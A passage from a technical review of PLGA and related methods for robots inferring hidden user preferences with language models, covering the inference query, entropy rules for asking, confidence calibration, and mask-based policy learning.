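It is unclear whether GPT-4 was given the instruction. The formula for the query includes the instruction, ℓ, and Peng and colleagues say the query on Spot described the task, but the prompt printed in their appendix has no place for it. The instruction would help, because someone throwing away a can has probably not come into the room to fetch a drill.

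In probabilistic terms, the model draws candidate preferences θᵢ from a distribution and also states how probable each one is:

θᵢ ~ P(θ | s, s′, ℓ, Δ = 1)

The estimate is the candidate with the highest stated probability. Peng and colleagues assume that a language model has a good sense of this distribution from its training, and the method does not calculate it. By Bayes' rule, the correct distribution would be

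P(θ | s, s′, ℓ, Δ = 1) ∝ P(Δ = 1 | s, s′, ℓ, θ) · P(θ | s, s′, ℓ)

The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with preference θ would act differently in these two scenes. The second is the prior.

Suppose five candidates have equal prior probability, and use the costs from the earlier worked example. Given only that Δ is 1, "avoid electronics", "avoid sharp tools" and "avoid clothing" each have a probability of 0.30, "only length matters" has 0.07 and "avoid anything on the floor" has 0.03. The actual walks would all but rule out "avoid clothing", but Δ does not separate the three leading candidates, so any ranking among them has to come from the model's assumptions about what people usually care about.

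The scores must add up to 1, so the list also leaves no probability for a preference the model did not propose. For example, a person might go around the drill because it belongs to a neighbour. The invented list does not include that preference, and its scores would not show that it is missing.

### Why two scenes are easier than one

A language model could also suggest preferences from a single scene and the instruction. Peng and colleagues decided against this because the number of possible preferences grows quickly with the number of objects. If a room contains ten objects besides the can and the bin, and the person may or may not care about each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. With the 48 types of object in the simulated tabletop environment, there are about 281 trillion.

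Now suppose two rooms share nine of these ten objects, and one has a shirt where the other has a drill. If the change in behaviour is not due to chance, it must involve the shirt, the drill or both, which leaves three possibilities. The person may also care about some of the nine shared objects, but those alone cannot explain the change.

Which property of the drill matters is still unclear. The model's general knowledge is most useful here, because the model can use it to generalize from the drill to a category such as electronics, which also includes the laptop. The same reasoning works for properties other than the type of object. In one simulated task, the instruction is "bring me a tomato" and the hidden preference is for ripe ones. A model told that the tomato was red in one scene and green in the other has a good chance of guessing that preference.

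The advantage shrinks as the scenes become less alike. With k differing objects there are 2ᵏ − 1 possibilities, so two rooms that differ in twenty objects give over a million possibilities. Even the simulated scenes contained a distractor chosen at random, such as a flower near the stove, so the lists of differences could include irrelevant objects. Captioning errors make the lists longer. If the captioner calls the same object a can in one room and a tin in the other, a program that looks for exact word matches will list it as two differences.

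Several pairs of scenes could show whether the preference concerns the stove or the flower, because the flower would be missing from some of them. But PLGA queries the language model about each pair separately and has no step that combines the answers. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not designed to be iterative.

### What the query leaves out

A second person might do the reverse of the first, going around the shirt and walking straight over the drill. The prompt would be the same, word for word, because it would contain the same lists of shared and differing features and the same statement that the trajectories differ. If the model answers "avoid electronics" both times, it is right about the first person and wrong about the second.

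This ambiguity would disappear if the prompt also included the fact that the detour was in the drill room. The model could then drop the two candidates in the table that do not fit, and the scores of the other three would rise to 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15.

The robot still gets some of this information, because the policy learns from the recorded actions. PLGA uses the inferred preference only to decide which objects stay in the mask. "Avoid electronics" and "fetch electronics" would produce the same mask, and the policy would learn from the demonstrations to go around the drill in either case.

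Confusing electronics with clothing is more serious. Suppose GPT-4 had answered "avoid clothing" for the original walks. The mask would show the shirt and hide the drill, and the policy would learn to walk straight when it detects a shirt and detour when the floor looks empty. It would probably pass the test on Spot, walking straight over the trousers and going around a laptop that the mask had hidden. But it would also detour in a room with nothing on the floor. A robot that built a reward directly from the sentence "avoid clothing" would do worse, going around the trousers and walking over the laptop.

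The query also leaves out distance. One person may pass 20 cm from the drill and another a metre away, and both may be described as avoiding electronics. Peng and colleagues mention that a later version could use the distance kept from obstacles.

Peng and colleagues say they leave the movement out because behaviour is hard to caption and asking people to narrate every demonstration would be too burdensome. Objects have established names, but the same walk could be described as going left, keeping 80 cm from the drill or taking the side by the window. Which description is useful depends on the preference, which the robot has not yet inferred.

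A simpler option would have been to calculate a few fixed measurements, such as the shortest distance to each object, and add them to the prompt. For the two walks, these would have shown which object the person avoided and by how much. But someone would have to choose the measurements in advance, and a preference about speed or the angle of a cup would go unnoticed if no measurement covered it.

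PLGA's first simulated experiments were unlikely to reveal the loss from leaving out the movement. Peng and colleagues chose hidden preferences that people generally have, such as avoiding hot objects, so the model's assumptions were usually roughly right without it.

### Describing the movement in text or numbers

Other researchers soon gave language models information about the behaviour itself. ALGAE, a related 2024 method in which the model proposes missing reward features, uses full trajectories. *APRICOT* (2024) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to convert video demonstrations into written ones. A language model then infers the preference from the written demonstrations.

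*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) builds on PLGA's idea of a comparison but changes what the language model compares. The robot attempts the same task as the user, using its current guess about the user's preferences. The language model then receives both trajectories, described in words, and suggests preferences that would explain the difference. Both trajectories come from the same scene, so the difference cannot be due to a different room.

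The tests used two writing tasks and a 5 × 5 grid with seven objects. In the grid, each simulated user liked one shape and one colour and disliked one of each. Adding the comparison improved results by 2.3% on average, but it made no clear difference in the grid, the only task with movement. The average reward there was 1.24 without the comparison and 1.18 with it, and both figures varied by at least 0.2 between runs.

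The task was difficult partly because the written trajectories were incomplete. Users also picked up objects they were indifferent to if these lay on the shortest path, and the text did not show which objects those were. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues left this information out on purpose, because "motion is inherently difficult to encode in language".

Hwang and colleagues gave the model coordinates instead of captions. In their experiment with the robot arm and the mug, each trajectory is a table of 21 time steps with 19 numbers each, covering the position and orientation of the gripper and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. They gave GPT-5 one table for the demonstration, another for the shortest path between the same two points, and a vague command that named either the relation without the object ("stay away") or the object without the relation ("table"). GPT-5 had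 to complete the command by explaining how the demonstration differed from the shortest path.

The model's answers included the right command in 76.4% of cases, with an average of 1.12 answers per case. Since there were three objects and two relations, a single random guess would have been right about 42% of the time. When the command is only "table", the model has to determine whether the mug was moving towards the table or away from it, but PLGA's query gives it no way to do so.

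Comparison with the shortest path would also reveal the preference of someone who goes around both the shirt and the drill, which Δ misses.

This problem was still easier than the one with the can and the drill. The user always supplied half of the answer, only one preference was active at a time, and the simulator provided exact positions. The prompt also included advice on how to measure, such as using horizontal distance for bulky objects like the person.

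### Showing the model video or drawn paths

A larger test separates the ability to infer a preference from the ability to interpret video. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 290 household preferences, and its 2026 revision reports results for recent models. A model receives three unlabelled demonstrations from a simulated home, then a vague instruction in a new scene, and has to name the preference that applies.

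Some models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, received video frames, while others, such as GPT-5.5, received exact logs of the actions and objects. Xu and colleagues also ran each model without the demonstrations to measure how much they helped.

| Model and type of preference | With demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, where things go or how to handle them | 92.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5, the order of steps | 78.0% | 18.7% |
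| Gemini 3.1 Pro, where things go or how to handle them | 63.3% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the order of steps | 52.1% | 14.3% |

With logs, GPT-5.5 could guess most preferences about where things go without any evidence about the person, presumably because these preferences match common habits. Preferences about the order of steps are more personal, and the demonstrations made a large difference in inferring them. A high score on inferring preferences may therefore be weak evidence that a model used the demonstrations, unless the same test is run without them.

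The lower scores with video support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that turning movement into words is the harder part. But the researchers did not test any model on both kinds of input, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models. In one typical failure, the demonstrations showed someone washing fruit before cutting it, but Gemini's plan was to cut the fruit without washing it first.

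The main tests also left out 75 preferences about fine details of an action, such as how thickly to slice or how far to fill a cup. These are the benchmark's closest match to a preference about how wide a detour to make.

Two studies from 2026 examined the shape of a movement more directly. In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026) drew several possible robot paths as coloured dots on an image of a room and asked vision-language models which path matched a wish, such as staying away from the lamp. This is easier than inferring the wish, because the model is given the wish in words. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL, chose correctly in 71.4% of the navigation problems and 65.5% of the robot-arm problems. In navigation, it did better on wishes about distance from objects (74.4%) than on wishes about the style of the path (63.9%). The study also tested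 GPT-4o. Both models are now old.

The models' accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers presented the paths. The models were less accurate when they scored each path in a separate image than when they saw all the paths together, probably because they did not apply the same standard to every image. Rows of small screenshots of the moving robot gave results only slightly better than chance. For PLGA, this suggests showing both walks side by side, although they take place in different rooms and cannot be drawn on one image. The models also often failed to identify the shortest or longest path, which a program can calculate exactly.

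Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, came closest to the question of the wide berth. They showed a vision-language model three frames of a simulated robot arm and asked whether it had made a narrow or a wide (20 to 25 cm) detour around an obstacle. The model, a small version of Qwen3-VL with no special training, was right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Across five such questions, including whether the arm had grasped an object high or low, it averaged 51.8%.

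A recogniser that Hong and colleagues trained on labelled demonstrations of other tasks reached 92% on the detours and 96.4% on average. It also received the arm's position at each frame, so training alone does not explain the improvement. A larger model given more frames might also have done better than the untrained one. The recogniser needed 1,600 labelled demonstrations for each question, and it can only choose between the answers it was trained on. It could add the width of the detour to a prompt like PLGA's, but a language model would still have to suggest why the person kept away from the drill.

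## When the robot should ask the person instead of guessing

Once the language model has scored its candidate preferences, the robot can act on the top one or ask the person. Peng and colleagues call PLGA passive when it always guesses and active when it may ask. They ran the passive version on Spot and tested the active one in simulation, with personal preferences such as a favourite food.

### The entropy rule

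Active PLGA decides by the entropy of the scores, which measures how evenly they are spread over the candidates. For k candidates with scores p₁ to pₖ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 if one candidate has a score of 1, and its maximum is log k, when all k candidates have equal scores. If H is below 1.0, the robot accepts the top candidate. Otherwise it asks the person to describe their preference and uses the answer in place of the guess in the query that builds the abstraction.

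The value of H depends on the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms give it in nats and base 2 gives it in bits, a number 1.44 times as large. Peng and colleagues do not state which base they used, and the decision often depends on it:

| Scores | H in nats | H in bits | Decision in nats | Decision in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.50 | 2.16 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.54, 0.31, 0.15 | 0.98 | 1.41 | Guess | Ask |
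| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.16 | Guess | Ask |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | Guess | Ask |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.47 | Guess | Guess |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.31 | 1.90 | Ask | Ask |

The top row shows the invented scores for the walks past the shirt and the drill. The next row omits the two candidates that do not fit the actual walks. With this shorter list, and with uncertainty measured in nats, the robot would act on "avoid electronics", although the model gives it only a 54% chance of being right.

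With two candidates, the entropy H in nats can never exceed 0.69, so the robot would guess even when both are equally likely. PLGA's prompt does not fix the number of candidates, so the same threshold is stricter for some lists than for others. Dividing H by log k, where k is the number of candidates, solves this. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) does the same to compare entropies across different numbers of answers. The base of the logarithm also cancels out, so two equal scores always give 1, and scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 always give 0.73. Someone would still have to choose a new threshold.

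The wording of the candidates can also change whether the robot asks. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to "avoid electronics" and 0.1 to "avoid sharp tools", so the robot guesses. The model might instead split the 0.9 among three phrases that mean the same thing, giving 0.3 each to "avoid electronics", "keep away from electronic devices" and "stay clear of gadgets". H then rises from 0.33 to 1.31, and the robot asks an unnecessary question.

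Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning before calculating H, so paraphrases count as one answer. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) traces the method to work from 2023. A common approach groups two answers if a second model classifies each as implying the other. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) drops the second model and groups answers by their distance in a numerical representation of meaning.

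Either kind of grouping would merge the three phrases about electronics. It is less clear whether to merge "avoid electronics" and "avoid laptops", since the first implies the second but not the other way round. They should probably stay separate, because they lead to different behaviour around a phone.

Grouping does not help when the model is confident and wrong. If the model gives 0.95 to "avoid clothing" and 0.05 to "avoid electronics", H is 0.20 and the robot does not ask. In the University of Oxford's 2024 announcement of the semantic entropy method, the researcher Farquhar warned that if a model "makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that".

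### The check on ambiguous tasks

Peng and colleagues tested whether the entropy is higher when a preference is hard to guess. They added three scenarios to the simulated tabletop tasks: picking up a favourite food, putting food on a preferred dish, and avoiding a particular type of object while sweeping. The entropy was higher in these scenarios than in the nine earlier ones, where the hidden preferences were common ones such as avoiding hot objects (t(10) = −3.49, p = 0.005).

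This shows that GPT-4's scores contained some information about ambiguity. But Peng and colleagues chose the threshold of 1.0 after seeing these results, so the check cannot show how well that threshold would work on new tasks. The check also compared groups of scenarios, whereas a robot needs to detect when its guess about a particular person is wrong. Peng and colleagues did not measure how often wrong guesses came with high entropy in this check.

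### The study with 12 participants

Peng and colleagues then recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29 for a computer-based study. Each participant learned about the simulated environment and its features, then read six short background stories, two for each task. In one story, guests were about to arrive for dinner, which might make plates and bowls more relevant than boxes.

Participants used both methods, in an order that varied from person to person. With active PLGA, they described their preference in a sentence. With active LGA, they saw the language model's list of relevant features and typed corrections to it, with the full list of features available for reference. Afterwards, they rated both methods on seven-point scales based on a standard workload questionnaire.

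| Rating | Difference between active PLGA and active LGA |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | Lower with PLGA, t(11) = −2.46, p < 0.05 |
| Physical demand | Lower with PLGA, t(11) = −2.54, p < 0.05 |
| Feeling rushed | Lower with PLGA, t(11) = −7.40, p < 0.001 |
| Frustration | Lower with PLGA, t(11) = −8.48, p < 0.001 |
| Effort | Lower with PLGA, t(11) = −8.99, p < 0.001 |
| Perceived performance | No significant difference, t(11) = 1.60, p = 0.14 |

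Peng and colleagues call this result "not surprising", since writing a sentence is easier than going through a list. The study also did not test the entropy rule. Participants stated a preference in every scenario, so the ratings measure how hard it is to answer but not how annoying it is when a robot interrupts at the wrong moment.

The researchers also trained policies on the participants' preferences. Policies that used the participants' answers (active PLGA) succeeded more often than those from passive PLGA, passive LGA or plain behavioural cloning. Of these three alternatives, passive LGA did best, although it ignores hidden preferences. Guessing personal preferences with PLGA therefore brought no advantage over ignoring them, which is a good reason to ask. Peng and colleagues report a significant difference between active PLGA and passive LGA (p < 0.05), but no test against passive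 PLGA, which would have isolated the effect of asking.

The researchers judged success against the feature lists that the same participants had written with active LGA, so the test could not include a preference that nobody could write down. If someone disliked a certain kind of plate but couldn't say what was wrong with it, both their sentence and their list would leave it out, and the policy would still count as correct. Participants also found active LGA the more frustrating method, so some may have written their lists carelessly. People can also misreport their reasons, and this comparison would miss any error that a participant made in both the sentence and the list.

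### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

The entropy rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. PLGA's scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated, because the prompt only requires them to add up to 1.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, whose confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The gap depended on difficulty. In one task, the models predicted the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the prediction was right within a given margin. They stated 34.2% confidence for a margin of one year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, when it was 92.0%. Inferring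 a stranger's preference from two scenes is closer to the hard end, where overconfidence would make the robot guess too often.

Models that reason before answering did much better in this task. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between models. It tested 15 models from 2025 and 2026 on 200 four-choice questions, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and guessing at random with 25% confidence gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five models did worse than random guessing.

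One group of questions in this benchmark resembles the favourite-food scenario because only someone who had been there could answer them, for example the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Most models stated about 25% confidence on such questions, and the better ones were right more often than that. The strongest models of early 2026 therefore reported low confidence when they were guessing, at least with four fixed answers to choose from. In PLGA, the model also has to generate the possible answers.

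In PLGA, GPT-4 proposes the candidates and rates them in the same reply. This is a weakness because *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are better calibrated about an answer if it appears to come from the user. A second query that presents the candidates as the user's suggestions would be an easy improvement. A threshold tuned for one model may also make the robot ask constantly or never when used with another. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found that confidence varied more between models than between product catalogues, with averages of 73 out of 100 for a Claude model and 85 for a Mistral model.

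A language model's internal activity may be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal activity, and this signal was almost unrelated to their stated confidence. Using it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell the use of their models usually don't give.

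### An entropy rule put to the test

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) contains the closest test of a rule like PLGA's. A person describes a puzzle piece, and a vision-language model has to pick it from 24 similar ones that the person cannot see. The researchers asked the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and calculated the entropy of these probabilities.

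GPT-4.1 was well calibrated on average, with a stated confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 53%. But its confidence was a poor guide to which placements were wrong. A randomly chosen correct placement had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a rule that flagged placements as doubtful when the entropy was above its median would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of the correct ones.

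The entropy reflected some kinds of difficulty but not others. Making the descriptions vaguer raised the error rate from 0% to 77% and the entropy from 1.29 to 2.77 nats. Adding pieces that looked like the right one raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the entropy. The model often moved most of its probability to a wrong piece instead of spreading it over the look-alikes.

PLGA's favourite-food scenario resembles a vague description, where entropy works. The drill scenario is more like a puzzle piece with look-alikes, because "avoid electronics", "avoid sharp tools" and "avoid hard obstacles" all fit the same detour. If language models handle preferences the way they handle puzzle pieces, GPT-4 might be highly confident in one of the three, and the robot would not ask. The check with 12 scenarios could not have revealed this problem.

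### What a question is worth

Entropy also doesn't account for what the robot would do with the answer. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "avoid electronics" and "avoid hard obstacles", and the robot is about to pass a laptop. It should go around under either preference, so the answer would not change the route. If the next object is a cardboard box, the right route depends on the preference, but an unnecessary detour adds only a few steps, and the robot may do better to take it than to interrupt someone.

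*MIGU* (2026), a method for robots that carry out ambiguous instructions, compares the expected value of acting on the most probable interpretation with that of first asking the best yes-or-no question. A robot inferring hidden preferences could make a similar comparison. The comparison could also take into account that stepping on a laptop is worse than walking around a box, but it would still need reliable probabilities.

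Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, kept an entropy rule but added a cost of interruption. Their robot helps a person cook and asks when

H > C(t) · log n

where n is the number of plausible goals. The cost C(t) is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which prevents the robot from asking several questions in a row. The factor log n makes the threshold fair to lists of different lengths. To choose what to ask, the robot estimates how much each possible question would reduce the entropy. "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" is useful if the candidates are porridge and a parfait.

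In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot's top guess was the right dish 57.5% of the time when it asked no questions. When it asked an average of about two questions per session, this rose to 75.2% with a small language model and 78.9% with a larger one. The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their goal. The researchers also tried the system on a real robot, but with only three people from their own group.

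A good question must also be one the person can answer. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) starts from a language model's estimate of a person's preferences and updates it as the person compares pairs of routes. The program ranks possible comparisons by how informative they are, and a language model picks the first one near the top of the list that it predicts the person can answer. With simulated users in a route-planning task, this step raised the share of answerable questions from 43% to 58%. Without it, the program tended to choose comparisons that were too close to call, because those ranked as the most informative.

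PLGA's open question about the reason can resolve ambiguities that such comparisons leave. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a person who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. The choices alone cannot show whether size or colour matters, but a short reason such as "because it picks up the large box" can. Similarly, one sentence about the drill could show whether the person's preference concerns electronics or sharp tools, without a third walk.

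The right question also depends on what information the robot is missing. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without being told, suggests that the assistant ask about the person's habits if it is relying on what most people want, and about the current situation if it already knows those habits. If the problem is an unreliable sensor, it may be better to wait. For example, a robot that has mistaken the drill for a toy should look again before asking the person about toys.

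### Asking after mistakes

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, present a method called CLIPR that asks questions at the start and later only when its decisions get worse. It chooses between listed actions, such as bringing iced tea, hot coffee or cola, and does not observe movement. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads about ten example situations, without the right answers, and looks for properties on which the options differ, such as temperature or sweetness.
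2. It asks the user about properties that are still unclear, until it judges that it knows enough or reaches a limit on the number of questions.
3. It writes the answers down as numbered rules, for example "Always serve drinks cold", and uses these rules for later decisions.
4. The user accepts each decision or names a better one. If accuracy falls well below its usual level, the model may ask a further question and propose new rules.

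CLIPR replaces its old rules only if the new ones are at least as accurate on the decisions made under the old rules. Hyk and Saisubramanian tested this check with a simulated user who deliberately gave misleading answers. The check rejected 25 of 33 proposed changes, and accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than without it.

CLIPR's later questions depend on actual mistakes, so it relies less than PLGA on the model's confidence. But it needs feedback on every decision, and the robot has to make a mistake before it asks. Such mistakes are less acceptable with laptops on the floor than with cold drinks.

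Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with zero-shot prompting, TidyBot and GATE. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only the request. TidyBot, a 2023 method, uses a language model to turn a few examples of a person's choices into general rules. GATE asks open questions but keeps the conversation instead of writing rules. The figures are average accuracies over four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

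| Dataset | CLIPR | GATE | TidyBot | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiK (kitchen requests) | 83.3% | 64.0% | 75.3% | 50.3% |
| Housekeep (where objects belong) | 47.8% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 28.0% |
| Mobile Manipulation (which item to fetch) | 67.1% | 60.3% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

TidyBot's rules helped in the kitchen but not with fetching. In the fetching dataset, the user strictly ranked the items of each kind, such as Coke before Pepsi before Sprite, and 11 examples probably showed too little of that ranking. Both methods that asked questions were about twice as accurate as TidyBot on fetching. On Housekeep, CLIPR still got more than half of the decisions wrong.

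The comparison does not show exactly how much the questions contributed, because CLIPR also received feedback during the test. Simply showing the model the kitchen examples with the right answers gave 82.8%, almost the same as CLIPR. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, played the users and answered from fixed written profiles. Like the feature lists in the PLGA study, these profiles contained only preferences that someone had put into words.

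Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, who answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences. In situations similar to the examples, CLIPR was right 84.0% of the time and GATE 69.5%. In less familiar situations, the figures were 87.3% and 85.3%, and the difference was not significant. A third method, which learned from users' corrections, was right 61.4% of the time in similar situations and 80.5% in less familiar ones. Participants found CLIPR less tiring and frustrating than the other two, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately.

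CLIPR assumes that a person's preferences stay the same, and its check on new rules can make it slow to follow a real change. Suppose a person has accepted 30 cold drinks and then, when winter comes, rejects five and asks for hot ones instead. The old rule, "serve drinks cold", is right in 30 of the 35 cases and "serve drinks hot" in only five, so CLIPR keeps the old rule. "Serve drinks hot in winter, and cold otherwise" would be right in all 35, but the model can only apply it if the description of the situation includes the season.

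## Turning an inferred preference into a learned policy or reward

A preference such as "avoid electronics" is expressed as a sentence, whether the robot guessed it or the person said it. But a policy needs images or numbers as input, and a reward function must score every trajectory. PLGA turns the sentence into a filter on the camera image. The later methods Masked IRL and QuickLAP instead use language models to shape a reward function.

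### From the sentence to the mask

PLGA queries GPT-4 again to decide what the abstraction should keep. Each prompt describes a robot arm learning to follow a command, lists every object type and colour in the environment, and contains one question about whether the target object could have a particular type or colour. GPT-4 reasons step by step, then answers yes or no. The simulator has 48 object types and 17 colours or textures, which makes 65 questions. The questions do not mention a particular room, so the same answers apply to all rooms.

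An object is relevant if both its type and its colour are. As in LGA, the policy receives a mask with ones at the pixels of relevant objects instead of the image, and training minimises the same squared error:

L = E[ ‖π(f(s, ℓ, θ̂)) − a‖² ]

Here f is the abstraction and θ̂ is the preference that the robot guessed or the person stated. For the walk to the bin, this works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives "throw away the can" together with "avoid electronics". It should answer yes for the can, the bin, the drill and the laptop, and no for the shirt and the trousers.
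2. The mask for the shirt room shows the can and the bin. The mask for the drill room also shows the drill.
3. The policy now has different inputs for the two rooms, so it no longer averages the two recorded walks. It can learn to walk straight when the way is clear and to detour around a patch of ones.
4. In a new room with a laptop on the floor, the mask shows the laptop as another patch of ones, and the policy detours.

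The policy treats the laptop like the drill because GPT-4's answer was yes for both and the mask has removed the colours and textures that would tell them apart. It learns nothing about electronics. The objects' shapes still differ, so a laptop may need a wider detour than a drill, and the recordings only show how to get around a drill.

If the robot had guessed "avoid sharp tools", the masks for the two training rooms would have been the same, and so would the trained policy. The mistake would only matter in the room with the laptop, where the mask would leave the laptop out and the robot would walk over it. A low training error is therefore no evidence that the guess was right.

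The printed prompt does not quite match this description. Peng and colleagues say that the query includes the estimated preference, but their template only has a place for the command, so they may have added the preference to the command. The question in the template is also only about the "target object". A drill that the robot should avoid is not a target, so a literal reader would answer no.

### Nine preferences on a simulated tabletop

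Peng and colleagues first tested passive PLGA, which always guesses, with a simulated arm on three kinds of task: picking up an object, putting one down and sweeping. Each task had three hidden preferences. The table shows which objects the researchers counted as relevant.

| Instruction | Hidden preference | Relevant objects |
|---|---|---|
| Bring me a tomato | A ripe one | Red or dark red tomatoes |
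| Bring me something to put food in | A food container | Bowls, containers, boxes |
| Bring me a cereal bowl | A dry one | Bowls, drying racks, drying towels, drying cloths |
| Put down my mug | Not on electronics | Everything except iPads, laptops and phones |
| Put down the pan | On a stable surface | Pans, coasters, pallets |
| Put away my food | In the right kind of container | Four foods, containers, boxes |
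| Sweep the food into the sink | Avoid hot objects | Food, sinks, stoves and pans in red or dark red |
| Sweep the dust into the container | Sweep only over suitable surfaces | Wooden or granite bins, containers and floors |
| Sweep the food into the sink | Avoid sharp objects | Three foods, sinks, knives, sharp blocks |

The mask should hide electronics when they are possible targets and show them when they are obstacles, so the mug task needs the opposite mask from the walk to the bin. Hiding the laptop keeps the arm from putting the mug on it, but a walking robot that couldn't see the laptop would step on it.

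Separate lists for types and colours can also remove objects that the task needs. In the task with hot objects, red means that a stove is hot. If the colour list is applied literally, it also keeps only red sinks, so the mask would leave out a steel sink even though the arm has to sweep the food into it.

For each preference, a program performed 20 demonstrations, ten with the decisive feature and ten without it. For example, it swept food around a hot stove ten times and straight across a cool one ten times. The demonstrations covered only some of the relevant objects, and the researchers tested each policy in five states drawn from the full range. They compared PLGA with goal-conditioned behavioural cloning and with LGA.

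PLGA tended to succeed more often than both baselines, but the difference was significant for only four of the nine preferences (one-sided t-tests, p < 0.05). If PLGA had no advantage, nine tests would give about 0.45 significant results on average, or 0.9 if the researchers tested each preference against both baselines, so four is still more than luck would normally produce. With five test states, a policy's success rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference. Peng and colleagues note the high variance and suggest more trials.

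The experiment tests the mask better than it tests the inference, because the researchers chose common preferences that a language model should already know. They also did not report how often GPT-4 named the right preference, so a failed trial could be due to a wrong guess, a wrong mask or a badly trained policy. A comparison with policies given the true preference would have separated the first cause from the other two.

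### The tests on Spot

On the real robot, Peng and colleagues tested the preferences for avoiding electronics and for using a recycling bin if there is one. They call the tasks "place the drink" and "throw away the can" but swap the names from one paragraph to the next. For the recycling preference, the demonstrations used a soda can and the tests used a water bottle.

Spot used only its front camera. One program divided the image into objects and another named them. The policy then predicted the whole sequence of actions from the first image, instead of choosing each action from the latest image. This made the data easier to collect, but the robot could not correct its route if it detected the laptop late.

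Peng and colleagues write that the policies completed both tasks "consistently", including the detour around a laptop after a demonstration with a drill. They give no success rate or number of trials, and they did not run LGA or plain cloning on the robot for comparison. The tests therefore show that the whole process, from two recordings to a detour around a new object, can work on a real robot, but not how reliably.

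Most of the failures came from captions, when the program found an object but could not describe it properly. This error is dangerous when the object is an obstacle, because a laptop without a usable name gets zeros in the mask, so the policy receives an image of an empty floor.

### What happens when the mask leaves out an obstacle

*RoboMP-DINOv2* shows how much this can matter. In one simulated task, an arm had to put a can in place, sometimes with an obstacle in the way. The masks covered the can and its destination but not the obstacle. In cluttered scenes with the obstacle present, success depended heavily on how the policy used the masks:

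| Use of the masks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Delete all other pixels | 0% |
| Delete all other points from a 3D scan | 3% |
| Add the masks to the full image as extra input | 3% |
| No masks, full image | 52% |
| Mark the selected regions, keep everything else | 80% |

The first two rows show that a policy cannot avoid an obstacle that the mask has deleted. The third shows that keeping the full image is not always enough, since that method reached 77% in clean scenes but failed almost completely in cluttered ones. In another task, placing a cube with no obstacle to avoid, deleting the rest of the 3D scan worked better than marking (78% against 56%).

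PLGA would have included the obstacle in the mask if it had inferred the right preference, so these figures measure the harm from a wrong guess or a missing caption. Marking the drill while leaving the rest of the image visible would reduce this harm, but it would also allow the policy to learn spurious correlations again.

A mask also does not specify what the robot should do with the objects it shows. PLGA relies on the demonstrations for that. In *PEEK* (2025), a vision-language model draws both a mask and a path for the robot to follow. On simulated cube stacking, paths and masks together outperformed masks alone by 20.8% but paths alone by only 7.9%. If the model knew the preference, it could draw a path around the laptop, and the policy would only need to follow that path.

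### Planning directly from the sentence

If the task consists of named steps, a language model can write the plan itself, without a mask or a trained policy. Xu and colleagues measured the errors at this stage on their benchmark of household preferences by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements of steps needed to turn the model's plan into the one the user wanted. The figures are for GPT-5.5, which received exact logs of the demonstrations.

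| Source of the preference | Where things go or how to handle them (about 16 steps) | The order of steps (about 36 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None stated, plan made directly from demonstrations | 6.07 | 21.92 |
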